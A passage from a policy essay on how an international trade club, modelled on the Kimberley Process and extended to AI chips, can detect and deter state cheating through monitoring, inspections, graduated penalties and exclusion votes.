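If a member would lose four times as much from exclusion (L) as it gains by cheating (G), the probability of detection (p) multiplied by the probability that detection leads to exclusion (q) must be more than 0.25 to deter it. With q at 0.2, no value of p is enough, because even if the members detected every violation, a cheating member would lose on average only 80% of what it gained. With q at 0.5, they would need to detect more than half of violations, and with q at 0.9, about 28%. Zimbabwe's government had little reason to fear better inspectors as long as its allies were likely to block exclusion.

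The size of L matters as well. It was close to zero for Venezuela, which had no official exports left. Iklé similarly doubted measures that only restored the situation before the agreement. Roberts quotes his summary of the cheat's view, "heads you lose, tails we're even". If a club only confiscates smuggled chips, the loss is about equal to the gain, so the smuggler still comes out ahead whenever he isn't caught.

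Harsher penalties can deter less if members are reluctant to impose them. Suppose a violator gains G by breaking the rules. If exclusion would mean a loss of 4G but there is only a 20% chance that members will impose it, the expected loss once they have detected the violation is 0.8G. If halving the violator's supplies would mean a loss of 2G and there is an 80% chance that members will do it, the expected loss is 1.6G.

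A token penalty can encourage large violations. *Incentives for Cheating Given Imperfect Detection* (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 1998) models nuclear forces and finds that large-scale cheating is the best choice when sanctions are small, while large sanctions keep cheating low. A government that expects the same small fine for hiding 100 chips as for hiding 10,000 has little reason to stop at 100. Penalties should therefore rise with the size of the violation.

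False accusations weaken deterrence too, because they punish honest governments. Lippitz and Strait (1989), in *Deterrence of Arms Control Treaty Evasion by Suspect Site Inspections*, compare what a state can expect if it complies with what it can expect if it cheats. If f is the chance of a false alarm, and members respond to true and false alarms alike, the condition becomes:

(p − f)qL > G

Suppose L is still four times G and q is 0.9. If monitoring caught 80% of violators but also accused 60% of honest members, cheating would still be profitable. Honest governments would probably be punished too, so cheating would raise a government's expected loss by only 0.72G.

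### A minimum design

On these illustrative numbers, a club could pass both tests without superb monitoring. Suppose it used the weak check on every member each year and sent inspectors after any alarm. Among the members they inspected, the inspectors would catch 90% of violators and wrongly report 1% of honest members. An accusation that passed both stages would be right 98% of the time, and even a friend of the accused who had thought a violation only 1% likely should now think it 92% likely. Together, the two stages would catch 54% of violations. If a violator lost four times as much from exclusion as it gained from the violation, members would need to exclude violators in just under half of the cases they detected to deter violations.

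To come anywhere near those figures, the club would need several rules that the Kimberley Process lacks or doesn't enforce.

The yearly check should compare a government's production figures with sources the government doesn't control, such as company accounts, geological surveys or chipmakers' delivery records. The inspectors must then collect their own evidence. If they only reread the ministry's ledger, the two stages aren't independent and the 98% figure is meaningless.

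Members should agree to compulsory inspections when they join, and inspectors should be able to arrive at a few days' notice. Lippitz and Strait warn that inspections can make detection worse. If members insist on confirmation from inspectors, a government can escape punishment by refusing entry or moving the evidence, even when satellites have already detected it. Refusal must therefore have its own consequence. If half of violators refused inspections but only 5% of honest states did, a refusal after a weak alarm would raise the estimated probability of a violation from 39% to 86%.

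Monitoring must include a search for undeclared sites, because sampling declared sites cannot find them. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend tracking AI chips through the supply chain rather than relying on finding secret data centres, which may be hard to detect and can split a large training run among them. They also expect whistleblowers and interviews to be effective. A diamond club would instead need inquiries in neighbouring countries and satellite images of diggings.

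A government could have ten days to explain an alarm, and the inspectors five more to arrive. They could report within 20 days of arriving, and the members could vote 15 days later, so the whole process would take 50 days. In Guinea, the Kimberley Process report alone took eleven months.

The club should publish the inspectors' conclusions and the accused government's reply before the vote on exclusion, so that outsiders can see whether it treats similar cases alike.

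Taking away the accused state's vote is necessary but wouldn't achieve much under a consensus rule. In a club of 60, if each of the other 59 members independently had a 2% chance of objecting, the chance that nobody objected would be only 30%. Allies tend to object together, so the real odds could be better or worse. Under a two-thirds rule, blocking a decision would take 20 objectors, more than the five governments that Human Rights Watch named as Zimbabwe's supporters.

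Even if two-thirds of members vote to exclude a member, an outvoted government may keep trading with it. Kimberley Process members would have to agree in advance to penalize any government that did so too. In a chip club, the vote would be useless if the few suppliers ignored it.

The draft by Scher and colleagues takes the opposite approach. Challenge inspections require consensus in a council that starts with only the United States and China, so it seems either country could block an inspection of itself. But the draft also supports each country's own intelligence gathering and lets the country act on what it finds. This is reasonable for two powers with satellites and the means to retaliate. A small importer would have neither and would depend on the club's findings.

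**Graduated penalties.** The response should become stronger as the evidence does:

| Evidence | Chance that the accusation is right | Response |
|---|---|---|
| One weak alarm | 39% | Written questions, then an inspection |
| Weak alarm and a refused inspection | 86% | Temporary stop on new shipments until inspectors get in |
| Weak alarm confirmed by inspectors | 98% | Restrictions in proportion to the violation, with a deadline for repairs |
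| Confirmed violation and a missed deadline or deliberate concealment | At least as high | Vote on exclusion |

The temporary stop has to start without a long negotiation. Under Scher and colleagues' rules for changing technical limits, the head of the treaty's technical body could tighten some limits immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. A club could let its chief inspector stop shipments on the same terms.

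People who took no part in the inspection should hear any appeal within a fixed time and be able to order a second test or visit. Restrictions could stay in place during the appeal if the accused member still refuses access. The club should also write down the conditions for readmission on the day it excludes a member, and keep inspecting if the government agrees. The prospect of readmission makes exclusion a somewhat weaker penalty, but without it an excluded government has little reason to repair its controls or let anyone see them.

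### Sovereignty, secrecy and cost

Governments will object that foreigners have no right to search their territory. The usual answer is that the club is voluntary, so a state can consent to inspections when it joins or stay out. This answer works better for diamonds than for chips, because a country that can't buy advanced chips elsewhere has little choice but to join. The objection would be much weaker if the supplier countries accepted the same inspections.

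Powerful states have resisted inspections they cannot refuse. In his 1987 speech, Nitze said that only "anytime, anywhere" inspections, with no possibility of refusal, could offer hope of a guarantee against hidden missiles. The United States didn't seek them because Soviet inspectors would have gained the same right on American soil. Yet he welcomed Soviet agreement in principle to chemical weapons inspections with no right of refusal. Governments evidently consider their own secrets, as well as what they hope to find, when deciding whether to accept such inspections.

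A club could start by giving inspectors a narrower right to enter declared sites at short notice, but other sites only if they have evidence from an independent source. Some violators would escape, though far fewer than under a rule that let the host choose the programme.

Secrecy is a stronger objection, but the club can limit what inspectors take away. Under the draft treaty, for example, they may not remove data or storage devices from a training facility. Accusers may also want to protect secrets, such as a satellite's abilities or an informant's name. The club could use secret intelligence to decide where to send inspectors and base its accusation only on what they found there, so that members wouldn't have to rely on another government's claims.

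The number of inspections looks manageable on the same assumptions. In a club of 60, the weak yearly check would lead to between four and five inspections a year. Adding a second independent check, and sending inspectors when either raised an alarm, would lead to about eight and raise the share of violations caught from 54% to 76%. The Kimberley Process already needs 12 routine visits a year to meet its own five-year limit. However, a club would have to pay inspectors to be ready at short notice, and more than half of these trips would be to honest countries. The club should cover those costs itself, or poorer members will have to pay for false alarms.

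Disagreements about whether monitoring is good enough often conceal disagreement about whether arms control is desirable at all, according to the foreword to Krass's book on verification, written at the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI. O'Neill likewise warned that opponents could block worthwhile treaties by demanding unambiguous evidence. A government that rejects 98% as too uncertain should have to state what figure it would accept.

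### Help before punishment

When the American and Soviet governments suspected each other of violating a treaty, they usually talked before they retaliated. According to UNIDIR (2019), the UN's disarmament research institute, their treaties created no independent body to settle disputes or enforce the rules. Each side judged the other's compliance from its own data and raised its doubts in a joint commission, and UNIDIR considers that this worked well over the years. Some apparent violations have innocent explanations, and a government can admit a mistake more easily in a private meeting than after a public accusation.

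Diamond-producing countries have another reason to want help before exclusion. Excluding Liberia wouldn't give its officials the skills and transport they lack, and it would push honest miners towards smugglers. Help now would also make later accusations easier to believe, because better records produce fewer false alarms. If training and equipment cut the false alarm rate from 5% to 1%, a weak alarm would be correct 76% of the time instead of 39%.

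An offer of help can become an excuse for doing nothing, as it did when Zimbabwe's supporters proposed it instead of suspension. The club should therefore offer help when a government lacks the means to comply, has admitted the problem and lets inspectors in. It should set a deadline for fixing the problem and keep suspect goods out of the trade until then. If a government conceals a violation or arrests the people who report it, the club doesn't need to offer training before suspending it.
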